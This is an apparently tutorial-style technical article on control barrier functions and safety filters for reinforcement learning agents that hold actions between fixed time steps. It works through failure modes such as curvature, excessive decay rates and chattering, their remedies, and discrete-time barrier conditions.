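# Barrier functions for reinforcement learning agents that act at fixed time steps

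## What a barrier function guarantees, and what changes when actions are held

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory for keeping a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a walking robot, inside a set of safe states. It assigns a number to every state, zero or positive when the state is safe, and a controller that respects it lets that number fall more and more slowly as it nears zero. Engineers mostly use it as a last check on another controller, which can then pursue its task without regard to safety. That suits reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic safety guarantee for standard, model-free reinforcement learning. But the mathematics of barrier functions assumes a controller that reacts continuously, whereas a learning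 agent holds each action for a time step before choosing the next.

### The system and its safe set

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the action u (control engineers say "input") is what the controller can choose. For a car on a race track, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a state of five numbers: two for position, then heading, speed and turning rate. The action has two, the forward and the angular acceleration. Most of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics:

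dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the system's motion when the action is zero, and the matrix g(x) converts the action into motion. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action enters only linearly.

A safety function h gives each state a number that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative elsewhere. The boundary of the safe set is where h = 0. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) counts a state as safe when h ≤ 0, which reverses every inequality.

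h must be chosen carefully, because a state can satisfy every requirement now and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a fast car one metre from a wall may have no room to stop or turn. Wang and colleagues separate the constraint set, which contains the states the designer permits, from the safe set, a part of it that the system can stay in forever. When they computed the largest safe set for their race car, it shrank inward from the track's edge as speed rose, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. "Safe" in this literature nearly always means that the safe set is forward invariant under the controller in question.

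### The derivative condition

Barrier functions build on a test for forward invariance that Nagumo found in the 1940s. For a system without actions, and an h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. The test does not restrict the interior, so a controller built directly on it does nothing until the state reaches the boundary and then has to act abruptly. Later work required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Control Barrier Functions*, that this is stronger than necessary. It prevents h from ever decreasing, so a robot that starts in the middle of a room is never allowed to approach a wall.

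The modern version lies between these extremes. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, work with the derivative condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero and the condition coincides with Nagumo's. Deep inside the safe set α(h) is large, and h may drop quickly. With control-affine dynamics the chain rule splits the left-hand side in two:

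dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

The first term, L_f h = ∇h·f, is the rate at which h changes when the action is zero. The second term contains the row vector L_g h = ∇h·g, which measures how strongly each component of the action changes h. For a fixed state, the condition is one linear inequality in u. A safety function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, for a suitable α, every state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Whether h qualifies therefore depends on which actions are available, so a function that qualifies with unlimited braking force may fail with real brakes.

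Most authors take α linear, according to *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026). Writing α(h) = a·h with a positive constant a, one can integrate the condition and obtain

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))·e^(−at)

so h may decay towards zero but cannot reach it in finite time from a positive start. The constant sets the character of the motion. With a = 1 per second, h may lose at most 63 percent of its value in a second; with a = 10 per second, it may lose that much in a tenth of a second. A small a slows the system down far from the edge, and a large one lets it come close at speed and corrects it late. In continuous time both are equally safe, provided the available actions suffice.

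If α is also defined for negative values of h, the condition still applies outside the safe set, where it forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues stress this in their 2019 survey because noise and modelling errors can push a real system across the boundary, and the same controller then brings it back.

### Why the condition must hold at every instant

The central theorem is that the safe set is forward invariant if h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and the controller u(x) is Lipschitz continuous (the action changes at most in proportion to the change in the state) and satisfies the derivative condition at every state. At any boundary point α(h) = 0, so dh/dt ≥ 0, and forward invariance follows from Nagumo's theorem. The converse holds if the safe set is closed and bounded. If some controller keeps the system inside such a set, then h is a CBF on that set, so requiring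 a CBF does not rule out any closed and bounded set that a controller could keep safe.

That one-line argument depends on the action being a function of the current state. When the state reaches the boundary, the controller has to be applying an action chosen for that boundary state. If it is still applying an action chosen earlier, for a state further in, the hypotheses place no limit on dh/dt at that moment. The exponential bound also needs the inequality to hold throughout, because it comes from integrating the inequality over time. Breeden and colleagues therefore require the condition to hold along the trajectory x(t) for all t ≥ 0, and state that satisfying it only at discrete moments is not sufficient.

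When actions are held, the proof breaks because the derivative condition has not been checked between switches. The condition can fail at the isolated instants when the action jumps without invalidating the proof. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) treats a barrier function that is not smooth because the controller updates at intervals, and still counts it as valid if the derivative condition holds at almost every moment.

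### The safety filter

A safety filter replaces the agent's proposed action u_p by the nearest action that meets the barrier condition. In continuous time it solves, at each state,

minimise ½|u − u_p|² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on the action no solver is needed. Let

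s = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u_p + α(h(x))

be the amount by which the proposal clears the condition. If s ≥ 0, the filter passes u_p unchanged. If s < 0, it returns

u = u_p − s·(L_g h)ᵀ / |L_g h|²

The safe actions form a half-space, and the formula moves the proposal perpendicularly onto the boundary, where dh/dt = −α(h). Linear limits on the action, such as a maximum force per motor, add linear constraints, so the problem remains a quadratic program.

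The formula divides by |L_g h|², so it works only if the action appears in dh/dt. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated with respect to time before the action appears. A rule about position has relative degree 1 if the agent commands velocity, and 2 if it commands force or acceleration, because force changes position only through velocity. The foot-placement rules for a walking robot in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues have relative degree 2. When the relative degree is 2, L_g h is zero, and the derivative condition allows either every action or none. The usual fix is to build a new function from h and its rate, for example dh/dt + p·h with a positive constant p, whose first time derivative contains the action. If both functions start non-negative, keeping the new one non-negative also keeps h non-negative.

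Relative degree can also vary across the state space. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that for an ellipsoidal safe set, L_g h can vanish along a line through the interior. On that line, the filter lets any proposed action through.

### The agent's loop

A learning agent with a safety filter repeats the same four steps every T seconds, where T is the sampling period:

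1. At time t_k = kT, sensors deliver the state x_k.
2. The agent's policy, the learned rule that maps states to actions, proposes an action.
3. The filter returns the nearest action u_k that meets its condition at x_k.
4. The actuators apply u_k until time t_(k+1), when the loop starts again.

The last step is the zero-order hold, which sets u(t) = u_k for all t from t_k up to t_(k+1). The state keeps changing while the action is fixed, and L_f h, L_g h and α(h) change with it, so an inequality that held at t_k may no longer hold a moment later. Brunke and colleagues state that the filter has certified only the first instant of each interval. Real control loops also add delays from solving the program and from communication.

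Engineers nevertheless run filters this way, and Brunke and colleagues note many successful hardware demonstrations, especially with short sampling periods. In 2016, Ames and colleagues cited closely related quadratic-program controllers running on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars at 200 Hz to 1 kHz. At those rates, the controller chooses a new action every one to five milliseconds, so little can happen between actions. These results do not necessarily carry over to an agent that decides ten times a second, because it holds each action twenty to a hundred times longer.

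Learning-based control also tends to leave out what happens between time steps. Its usual model maps x_k and u_k directly to x_(k+1), and Schoellig and colleagues define forward invariance in the same terms, as x_k lying in the set for every k. A matching discrete-time barrier condition, called the one-step condition, bounds h at the next sample instead of bounding its current rate of change. A training log with one state per step doesn't record the states in between.

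### Three different claims of safety

When actions are held, "the agent stays in the safe set" can mean three things, and papers do not always make clear which one they prove.

A system is safe at the sampling instants if h(x(kT)) ≥ 0 for every whole number k. Wang and colleagues use this definition in their discrete-time theory but note that in practice one should also consider the time between steps. The definition allows an inter-sample violation, in which the state leaves the safe set after one sample and returns before the next.

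A system is safe at all times if h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 0. The continuous-time theorem guarantees this, and it is what most people would understand by a guarantee that a robot never hits a wall. Breeden and colleagues aim for the same guarantee under zero-order hold. Safety at all times implies safety at the sampling instants, but the converse is not generally true.

A system is safe up to a bounded violation if it can leave the safe set only by a known amount, meaning that h never falls below some −ε or the state never goes further than a distance R from the set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reviews one way to make this precise, input-to-state safety, which the paper describes as a relation between the largest disturbance along a trajectory and how far the trajectory may stray. One can treat the difference between the held action and the action a continuous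 controller would be applying at that moment as a disturbance. A known top speed gives a cruder bound. If the state is safe at every sample, samples are T seconds apart, and the state moves at most v units per second, then it is always within vT/2 of a sampled state, and therefore of the safe set.

Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, prove a weaker guarantee that they call practical safety, which means that for every tolerance R there is a sampling period below which the sampled states stay within R of the safe set. The state may therefore be outside the safe set by up to R at the sampling times, and the guarantee does not cover the times between them. A short enough period exists for any R the designer chooses, but if the hardware fixes the period T, the designer cannot determine from the definition which R to expect.

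Taylor and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker claim because, they argue, guarantees for the time between samples usually rest on constants that are hard to estimate. Cautious estimates make the controller overly conservative, and the remedy, a very high sampling rate, may be impractical. They add that at high rates, a violation between samples can be inconsequential or too small to detect. This is reasonable for a slow machine that updates every millisecond. But a vehicle that moves at 10 m/s and decides ten times a second travels a metre between decisions, which is far enough for a violation to be noticeable.

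### A point in a disc

A very small example is enough to work through most of these questions with numbers. A point moves in the plane. Its state is its position q, in metres, and its action is its velocity u, with speed at most 1 m/s:

dq/dt = u, |u| ≤ 1

The point has to stay in a disc of radius 1 m around the origin, and the safety function is

h(q) = 1 − |q|²

In the notation above, f is zero and g is the identity matrix. The gradient of h is −2q, which has length 2 on the boundary, so dh/dt = −2q·u. The relative degree is 1 everywhere except at the centre, where the gradient vanishes. With α(h) = a·h the derivative condition becomes

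2q·u ≤ a(1 − |q|²)

Standing still satisfies the condition at every point of the disc, so h is a CBF despite the speed limit. The condition restricts only the outward part of the velocity. At 0.9 m from the centre, with a = 1 per second, that part can be at most about 0.11 m/s. Inside the disc, the closed-form filter keeps the velocity within the speed limit, because it only reduces the outward part of a proposed velocity that was already within the limit.

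The value of h is not a distance. It is 1 at the centre and 0.19 at 0.9 m from the centre, where the edge is 0.1 m away.

The agent chooses a velocity every T = 0.1 s and holds it until the next choice. During one hold the point moves in a straight line, q(t) = q_k + (t − t_k)u_k, for at most 0.1 m. The model is exact, with no noise or delay. If the filter enforces the derivative condition at every sample and the point still leaves the disc, the hold is the only possible cause.

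## How a condition checked only at the samples fails

The system can still leave the safe set when a filter enforces the derivative condition at every sample. The boundary may curve away from a straight motion, the permitted speed may be too high for the length of the hold, or the action may lose its influence on h. Each failure looks different in a log and needs a different fix.

### Curvature

The point starts on the edge of the disc, at (1, 0), and the agent proposes full speed straight up, u = (0, 1). This velocity is tangent to the circle, so q·u = 0 and dh/dt = 0. On the edge the derivative condition requires dh/dt ≥ 0, so the filter passes the proposal unchanged. A tenth of a second later the point is at (1, 0.1), where h = 1 − 1.01 = −0.01. It is half a centimetre outside the disc after a single action that met the condition.

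Multiplying out h at the end of the hold shows where the loss comes from:

h(q_k + T·u_k) = h(q_k) − 2T·q_k·u_k − T²|u_k|²

The derivative condition limits the middle term to at most aT·h(q_k) and does not restrict the last one. If the agent moves at speed v and uses its whole allowance (it "rides the constraint"), then

h_(k+1) = (1 − aT)·h_k − T²v²

With a = 1 per second, T = 0.1 s and v = 1 m/s, the next value of h is 0.9h − 0.01. If the point starts on the edge, h goes from 0 to −0.01, −0.019, −0.0271 and so on, and settles at −0.1, where h = 0.9h − 0.01. The point then circles at a radius of √1.1 m, about 4.9 cm outside the disc.

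The point can leave the disc even when the agent is not trying to leave. Suppose the point starts 0.9 m from the centre and the agent always proposes full speed at right angles to the line from the centre to the point. Inside the disc this proposal always satisfies the condition, and h drops by 0.01 per step. After 19 steps the point is on the edge, and the filter has not intervened. From the next sample on, a filter that also enforces the speed limit turns the velocity inward just enough to meet the condition, and the point drifts out to the same circle.

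The drift stops because outside the disc the condition makes h rise by aT|h| per step to first order, while the straight motion costs T²v². The two balance at

h = −Tv²/a

This is the floor for an agent that rides the constraint at speed v, as long as aT ≤ 1. Raising a lifts it:

| a (per second) | aT | Floor of h | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 4.9 cm |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 2.5 cm |
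| 5 | 0.5 | −0.02 | 1.0 cm |
| 10 | 1.0 | −0.01 | 0.5 cm |

At aT = 1 the floor equals −T²v², the loss from a single straight step. No value of a can do better, because the first step from the edge loses 0.01 before the filter can correct anything. A shorter period helps, since the floor is proportional to T. With a = 1 and decisions every millisecond, the point still ends up outside, but only by half a millimetre, which few experiments would detect. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* reports the same result in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where a held controller that started on the boundary violated the constraint regardless of the sampling frequency.

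Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove a bound of the same form for a velocity-controlled point and any continuously differentiable h, not only the disc's. The effect of curvature depends on the second time derivative of h while the action is held. This derivative is −2v² in the disc, and curvature helps when it is positive. For a round obstacle of radius 1 m that the point has to avoid, h = |q|² − 1, and the last term of the expansion becomes +T²v². A tangential step then takes the point away from the obstacle, and with aT ≤ 1 the point stays outside it throughout the hold. A filter that passes every test with round obstacles can therefore fail when the same robot has to stay inside a round area. Breeden and colleagues remove the floor by tightening the derivative condition according to a bound on the harmful second derivative.

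In a log, this failure appears as a small, steady negative value of h whenever the agent follows a curved boundary. The action is smooth, and the violation is visible at the samples themselves because the sampled states are outside the safe set. A sensor offset or a map error could look much the same, but changing the period or the speed can distinguish them. If sampling is the cause, halving the period halves the size of this negative value and halving the speed cuts it to a quarter, while a fixed offset does not change in either case.

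### A decay rate too high for the sampling period

Now put the point in front of a straight wall and let h be its distance from the wall in metres. Along a straight path h changes linearly, so curvature plays no part. The derivative condition limits the speed towards the wall to a·h. At exactly that speed, held constant, the point would reach the wall after 1/a seconds, whatever its distance. The hold has to end before then. In terms of h,

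h_(k+1) = (1 − aT)·h_k

and the next value is negative once aT exceeds 1. For decisions every 0.1 s, a can be at most 10 per second.

With a = 15 per second, the filter permits 0.9 m/s at 6 cm from the wall. A continuous controller would slow the point as it approached, but the held action carries it 9 cm, to 3 cm behind the wall. There the condition requires a retreat at 0.45 m/s, which brings the point back to 1.5 cm in front of the wall. If the agent keeps pushing towards the wall, the point then crosses it again, to 0.75 cm behind.

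The speed limit v bounds the overshoot. The deepest overshoot is v(T − 1/a), and it occurs when a step starts at a distance of v/a, the shortest distance at which the filter permits full speed. This overshoot is 3.3 cm for a = 15 and 5 cm for a = 20. As a increases, it approaches 10 cm, the distance covered in one step at full speed. A filter with a very large a behaves like one built directly on Nagumo's test, and when each action is held until the next sample, its correction comes up to one full step late.

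This failure is easy to recognise because h changes sign at every sample and the commanded velocity reverses with it. The swings die out if aT is below 2, stay the same size if aT = 2, and grow if aT is above 2 until the speed limit limits their size. With a = 25, the point can move back and forth at full speed between 5 cm in front of the wall and 5 cm behind it. Lowering a below 1/T ends the oscillation at once, which confirms the diagnosis.

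Designers run into this limit because raising a is the obvious fix for both the curvature floor and a filter that starts slowing the agent too far from the edge. High-gain feedback, which reacts strongly to small errors, has the same trade-off. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) notes that such a controller succeeds in continuous time if the gain is large enough, but can fail in sample-and-hold form if the gain or the sampling time is too large.

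Some methods for sampled systems include the limit aT ≤ 1 in their conditions. Breeden and colleagues set a = γ/T, with γ no greater than 1, in the condition they derive from discrete time. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) requires α(r) ≤ r for every positive r in its definition of a barrier function for sampled systems. Its α limits the loss per step instead of per second, so for a linear α this requirement is equivalent to aT ≤ 1.

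A designer cannot always choose a small a, however. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) derives an upper and a lower limit on the decay rate. The sampling period sets the upper limit. The lower limit comes from a safe controller computed in advance. If the filter requires a slower decay than that controller achieves, there may be no available action that meets the requirement. When the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no decay rate satisfies both, and the designer needs a shorter period, stronger actuators or a different h.

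For the flat wall, the bound aT ≤ 1 is enough to keep the point safe between samples as well as at them. In the disc, the bound does not remove the curvature floor.

### Where the action loses its influence on h

The third failure occurs where L_g h is zero or nearly zero, so the derivative condition hardly restricts the action. The action still moves the state, and h can depend strongly on the action after a short hold.

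Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, work through an example. The agent commands the acceleration u of a body on a line, and the safety function is

h = 1 − p₁·(position)² − p₂·(velocity)²

At the left end of this ellipse the body is at rest at −1/√p₁. There h, L_g h and dh/dt are all zero for any u, so every action passes the filter. After one hold,

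h = T²√p₁·u − T²(p₂ + p₁T²/4)·u²

which is non-negative only if u lies between 0 and 4√p₁/(4p₂ + p₁T²). With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 2, the values in their simulation, and a short period, the safe actions run from 0 to about 0.5. The actuator limits in that simulation are ±2, and the filter accepts the whole range.

Once the body has moved a little, L_g h is no longer zero and the filter becomes active again, but its correction may now be too large. The correction has size |s|/|L_g h|, so a modest shortfall s divided by a tiny L_g h gives a very large action. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, study when the smallest action that satisfies a barrier condition jumps or grows without bound. A large correction held for a full period can carry the state across the line where L_g h = 0, and the cycle begins again. This rapid switching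 between an active and an inactive filter, with high-frequency changes in the action, is called chattering.

States like this are hard to avoid. In their follow-up paper, Brunke and colleagues argue that if the input matrix g is constant and one smooth h describes a closed and bounded safe set, every level set of h contains at least one state where the filter is inactive. The result also requires a direction in the state space in which the action cannot push. At the state farthest in that direction on a level set, the gradient of h is perpendicular to every direction in which the action can push. The result does not apply to the point in the disc, because its action can push in every direction and L_g h vanishes only at the centre. It does apply to a body whose acceleration the agent commands, because no action changes the body's position directly.

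### Chattering at a thousand decisions per second

In the earlier paper on discrete-time implementations, Brunke and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a linear model that they identified from quadrotor data. Its two states are a position x₁ and a velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂
dx₂/dt = −0.09x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 18.09u

The safety function is h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂², with α(h) = h. The agent's policy is the constant action −0.1. The simulation starts at (0.5, −0.1) and runs for 15 seconds, and the filter solves its quadratic program every 0.001 s.

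The system leaves the safe set with or without the filter. With the filter, the action also swings between −3.20 and 2.04 before the system leaves. For this model L_g h is about −145x₂, where x₂ is the velocity, so it is zero whenever the velocity is zero. At x₂ = 0.001 its size is 0.145, and a shortfall of 0.1 in the derivative condition requires a correction of about 0.7, seven times the agent's proposed action. The decay rate does not explain the failure, since aT is only 0.001.

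Such large actions also make the curvature loss significant again, because it grows with the square of the action. Over one millisecond, curvature lowers h by about 0.013 at u = −3.20, roughly a thousand times as much as at u = −0.1. A period that is short enough for the agent's own actions may therefore be too long for the filter's corrections.

The hardware test used a Crazyflie 2.1, a 33-gram quadrotor that the filter had to keep from falling. The quadrotor could move only vertically, and the action was its thrust relative to what it needed to hover. The safe set was an ellipse centered at a height of 1.125 m and zero velocity, which allowed heights from about 0.25 to 2 m and speeds up to 0.5 m/s. The test began near 1.25 m with a constant proposed action of −0.05mg, which is 5 percent less thrust than hovering requires. The quadrotor again left the set both with and without the filter,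 and near zero velocity the filtered action jumped between −0.14mg and 0.37mg.

The paper gives the sampling period as 0.167 s. A thrust of 0.37mg above hover, held that long, would change the speed by 0.6 m/s, which is more than the ellipse permits in either direction. The period may be a misprint for 0.0167 s, which would match the 60 Hz of the later quadrotor experiment, so the result may not be evidence about slow agents.

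In a log that records |L_g h| next to the action, this failure appears as a burst of large, rapid changes in the action at states where |L_g h| is small, even though aT is far below 1. Chattering can also occur when the filter keeps overriding the agent, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes. In that case, it is better to change the agent's training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found less chattering in agents that trained with a predictive safety filter in the loop.

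### Three remedies and what they cost

Brunke and colleagues tried three changes on both the simulated system and the quadrotor.

**A penalty towards a backup policy.** The filter minimises

½|u − u_p|² + r/(2|L_g h|²)·|u − u_safe|²

still subject to the derivative condition. Here u_safe is the action of a backup policy that is known to be safe, and r is a weight. As |L_g h| shrinks, the second term takes over, and below 10⁻⁸ the filter applies the backup action outright. In simulation, with r = 1 and a backup action of zero, the chattering and the violation both disappeared. On the quadrotor, with r = 75 and hover thrust as the backup, some chattering remained, but only between −0.0016mg and 0.02mg, and the quadrotor stayed inside the set.

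This remedy adds almost no computation, but it needs a backup policy that leads the system back to states where L_g h is large enough. Otherwise the backup keeps control permanently. The penalty also acts deep inside the safe set, because it depends on L_g h and not on h. With the quadrotor's numbers and the derivative condition slack, the backup outweighs the agent at any vertical speed below about 3.6 cm/s, so an agent hovering in the middle of the room has to overcome the backup to start moving.

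Shifting or rotating the elliptical safe set moves the line on which L_g h vanishes, and the aim is to put that line where the agent's own policy is harmless. Brunke and colleagues rotated the set by 30 degrees. The system then crossed the line early, when the proposed action did no damage, and came to rest far from it. Neither the simulation nor the quadrotor showed chattering or a violation.

The rotated function is not automatically a CBF, so the designer has to verify again that it is one. The designer must also know where L_g h vanishes and how the agent behaves there. It is reasonable to require this knowledge when the policy is fixed and the starting state is known, but not when the agent is still learning.

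**Affine constraints.** The last remedy replaces the ellipse with a region bounded by straight lines, each with its own function h_i = p_iᵀx + b_i. The gradient of each function is constant, so if the designer chooses every p_i so that the action affects h_i, it does so at every state. In simulation, seven constraints removed both the chattering and the violation. On the quadrotor, five constraints ended the chattering, but a few states fell slightly outside the new region. The quadrotor stayed inside the original ellipse, and the filter returned it to the new region. Brunke and colleagues suggest that model error or the long sampling period caused these small violations.

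Linear constraints can describe only convex regions, and on the quadrotor they excluded a large part of the original safe set. Using more of them approximates the ellipse more closely but takes more computation.

Finding the states where L_g h vanishes may be computationally infeasible for systems with many states, or with a model or safe set that changes during operation. Brunke and colleagues recommend the penalty for these systems, which include many learning agents. Safety must then be proved for the backup policy instead.

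### Several smooth functions instead of one

The follow-up paper keeps the functions smooth but uses more than one. In its simulation, the safe set is the overlap of two large ellipses centred at velocities of about −1.3 and +1.3. Each function loses its dependence on the action only at the velocity of its own centre, and the overlap reaches only to velocities of about ±0.7, so both functions depend on the action at every state in the overlap.

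Even with the filter running at 10 kHz, a constant proposal of −1 caused chattering and violations with the single ellipse, but not with the pair. A quadrotor at 60 Hz also oscillated and left the set with the single function, but stayed inside with the pair.

The theoretical guarantee covers only some of these results. It applies only if the designer shrinks the safe set slightly to allow for the hold. At 10 kHz, a reduction of less than 0.001 in each h was enough, but at 100 Hz the quadratic program had no solution with the shrunken sets. The researchers ran the 100 Hz simulation without the reduction and saw much the same behaviour, but no theorem covers that run. For the single ellipse, no valid reduction existed even at 10 kHz, because the calculation assumes that the filtered action changes gradually with the state, and chattering makes it change almost arbitrarily fast.

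## The discrete-time condition and the shape of the safe action set

The discrete-time alternative to the derivative condition limits the value of h at the state predicted for the next sample. This prediction includes curvature and overshoot, and it still depends on the action at many states where L_g h is zero. However, the safe actions may no longer form a half-space, which can make the nearest safe action hard to find.

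### The one-step condition

Write the model as x_(k+1) = F(x_k, u_k), where F gives the state at the next sample if the actuators hold u_k for one period. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended control barrier functions to models of this kind and used them to steer a two-legged robot around moving obstacles. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, restate their definition for reinforcement learning. It rests on the one-step condition

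h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

and h is a discrete-time CBF if every state has at least one available action that meets it.

The proof of safety at the samples is a short induction. Suppose h(x_k) ≥ 0. Since 1 − γ is not negative, the right-hand side is not negative either, so h(x_(k+1)) ≥ 0. If the first sample is safe, every later one is too. Applying the condition k times also gives

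h(x_k) ≥ (1 − γ)^k·h(x_0)

which is the discrete counterpart of the exponential bound in continuous time. The bound also holds if the system starts outside the safe set, provided the filter can still meet the condition there. In that case h(x_0) is negative and the violation shrinks by at least the fraction γ at every step. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, prove the same bound for a more general kind of barrier function, whose values are matrices instead of single numbers.

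This proof uses no derivatives, so the action may jump from one step to the next and h may have corners. Squires and colleagues take advantage of this with a model aircraft that must respect upper and lower limits on both speed and pitch, and a minimum altitude. They write one function for each limit and use the smallest of the five values as h. The same action must meet the one-step condition for all five functions, which ensures that h meets it too.

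The proof assumes that an acceptable action exists at every step. Squires and colleagues describe a construction that guarantees this. They take any measure ρ of safety and an evasive manoeuvre, and define h(x) as the lowest value that ρ would reach if the agent carried out the manoeuvre from x onwards. After one step of the manoeuvre, the lowest value still to come is at least as high as before, so at any safe state the manoeuvre meets the one-step condition for every γ. However, evaluating h requires simulating the manoeuvre each time, and h can depend on the action in complicated ways.

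The one-step condition gives the right answer at points where the derivative condition gave the wrong one. In the example by Brunke and colleagues, every acceleration passed the derivative condition at the left end of the ellipse, but the one-step condition accepts only those that keep h non-negative at the next step.

### What γ means

γ is the largest fraction of h that the agent may use up in one step. With γ = 1 the condition reduces to h(x_(k+1)) ≥ 0, so the agent may go from the middle of the safe set to its edge in a single step. With γ = 0.1 it has to keep at least 90 percent of h. As γ approaches zero, the agent can no longer lower h at all, just like the robot that may never approach a wall.

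Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder* that a safe trajectory can violate the one-step condition. If γ = 0.1 and h falls from 1 to 0.5, the state is still safe but the step violates the condition. At γ = 1, the condition excludes only steps that end outside the safe set. In that case, every safe state has an acceptable action exactly when the set is controlled invariant, meaning that some available action always keeps the next sample inside the set. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions with Application to Lane Keeping* (2020) introduces discrete-time CBFs that are likewise necessary and sufficient for controlled invariance.

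Some papers replace the constant fraction with a function α and require h(x_(k+1)) − h(x_k) ≥ −α(h(x_k)). *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this condition and also requires α(z) ≤ z, which means γ ≤ 1 when α(z) = γz.

To translate between the continuous and the discrete condition, Wang and colleagues solve dy/dt = −α(y) for one sampling period, starting from the current value of h. The result is the lower bound on h at the next sample. With α(h) = a·h the bound is h·e^(−aT), so

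γ = 1 − e^(−aT) ≈ aT

when aT is small. At aT = 0.1 the exact value is 0.095, and at aT = 1 it is 0.63. The simpler γ = aT that Breeden and colleagues use is larger, so it permits a bigger drop in h per step.

The value of γ alone therefore does not show how cautious a filter is. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.2 with a period of 0.15 s, which corresponds to a decay rate of about 1.5 per second. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2026) uses the same γ with a period of 0.01 s, which corresponds to about 22 per second. Shortening the period without changing γ makes the filter more permissive.

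### Why the condition is not linear in the action

The derivative condition is linear in u because it uses only the gradient of h at the current state. The one-step condition evaluates h at a state that itself depends on the action. Even if the next state is affine in the action,

x_(k+1) = A(x_k) + B(x_k)u_k

the left-hand side of the condition is h(A + Bu), and any curvature of h along the directions in which the action moves the state carries over to the constraint. Agrawal and Sreenath accordingly found that the filter becomes a nonlinear program instead of a quadratic program. Under certain conditions it is a quadratically constrained quadratic program, in which the constraints may be quadratic as well as the objective. A linear model with a quadratic h leads to such a problem. This does not make it easy to solve, because quadratic constraints can still describe sets with holes in them.

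The next state may also not be affine in the action. A wheeled robot whose actions are speed and turning rate is control-affine in continuous time. But if it holds a turning rate ω for T seconds, it drives along an arc, and its next position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading plus ωT. In the aircraft model of Squires and colleagues, the action includes the bank angle, whose sine and cosine appear in the model, and the load factor, whose square appears in the drag.

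### Concave and convex safety functions

When the next state is an affine function A + Bu of the action u, the shape of h largely determines the shape of the safe action set. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and a function is concave if its graph never lies below the segment between any two points on it. If h is concave, h(A + Bu) is concave in u, and the actions that keep it above a given value form a convex set. The nearest safe action is then unique, and any local optimum a solver finds is also the global one.

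The disc from the earlier examples has the concave safety function h = 1 − |q|². The one-step condition becomes

|q_k + T·u_k|² ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)·h(q_k)

so the safe velocities themselves fill a disc, centred at −q_k/T. At the edge point (1, 0) with T = 0.1 s, its centre is (−10, 0) and its radius is 10. The tangential proposal (0, 1) lies about 0.05 outside this disc. The filter returns (−0.05, 0.995), which takes the point to another place on the edge. The outward drift that the derivative condition allowed does not occur. Because the safe set is convex and the motion is straight, the point also stays inside between the samples.

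For a round obstacle, h is convex, so the forbidden actions, those with h(A + Bu) < (1 − γ)h, form a convex set, and the safe actions are everything outside it. Paredes Salazar and colleagues call such a constraint reverse-convex. If h is linear in the next state, the safe actions form a half-space, and the filter is again a quadratic program as long as any limits on the action are linear.

The safe actions around an obstacle with straight sides do not form a convex set, even though each side gives a linear constraint. The agent is outside a polygon if it is beyond at least one of its sides, so the safe actions are a union of half-spaces. Requiring the agent to be beyond every side would give a convex constraint, but no position satisfies it if the polygon is bounded. Paredes Salazar and colleagues attribute the nonconvexity of such problems to this "at least one" condition.

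In a 2026 paper, Usevitch and two colleagues state that the filter's constraint has to be convex in the action at the current state, and that a nonconvex safe set does not by itself rule this out. They had written in 2025 that the constraints are convex if and only if every h is concave. The "only if" is too strong, because on a line, h = q³ is neither concave nor convex, yet the points where q³ exceeds a given value always form a half-line, which is convex.

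### An obstacle and two ways round it

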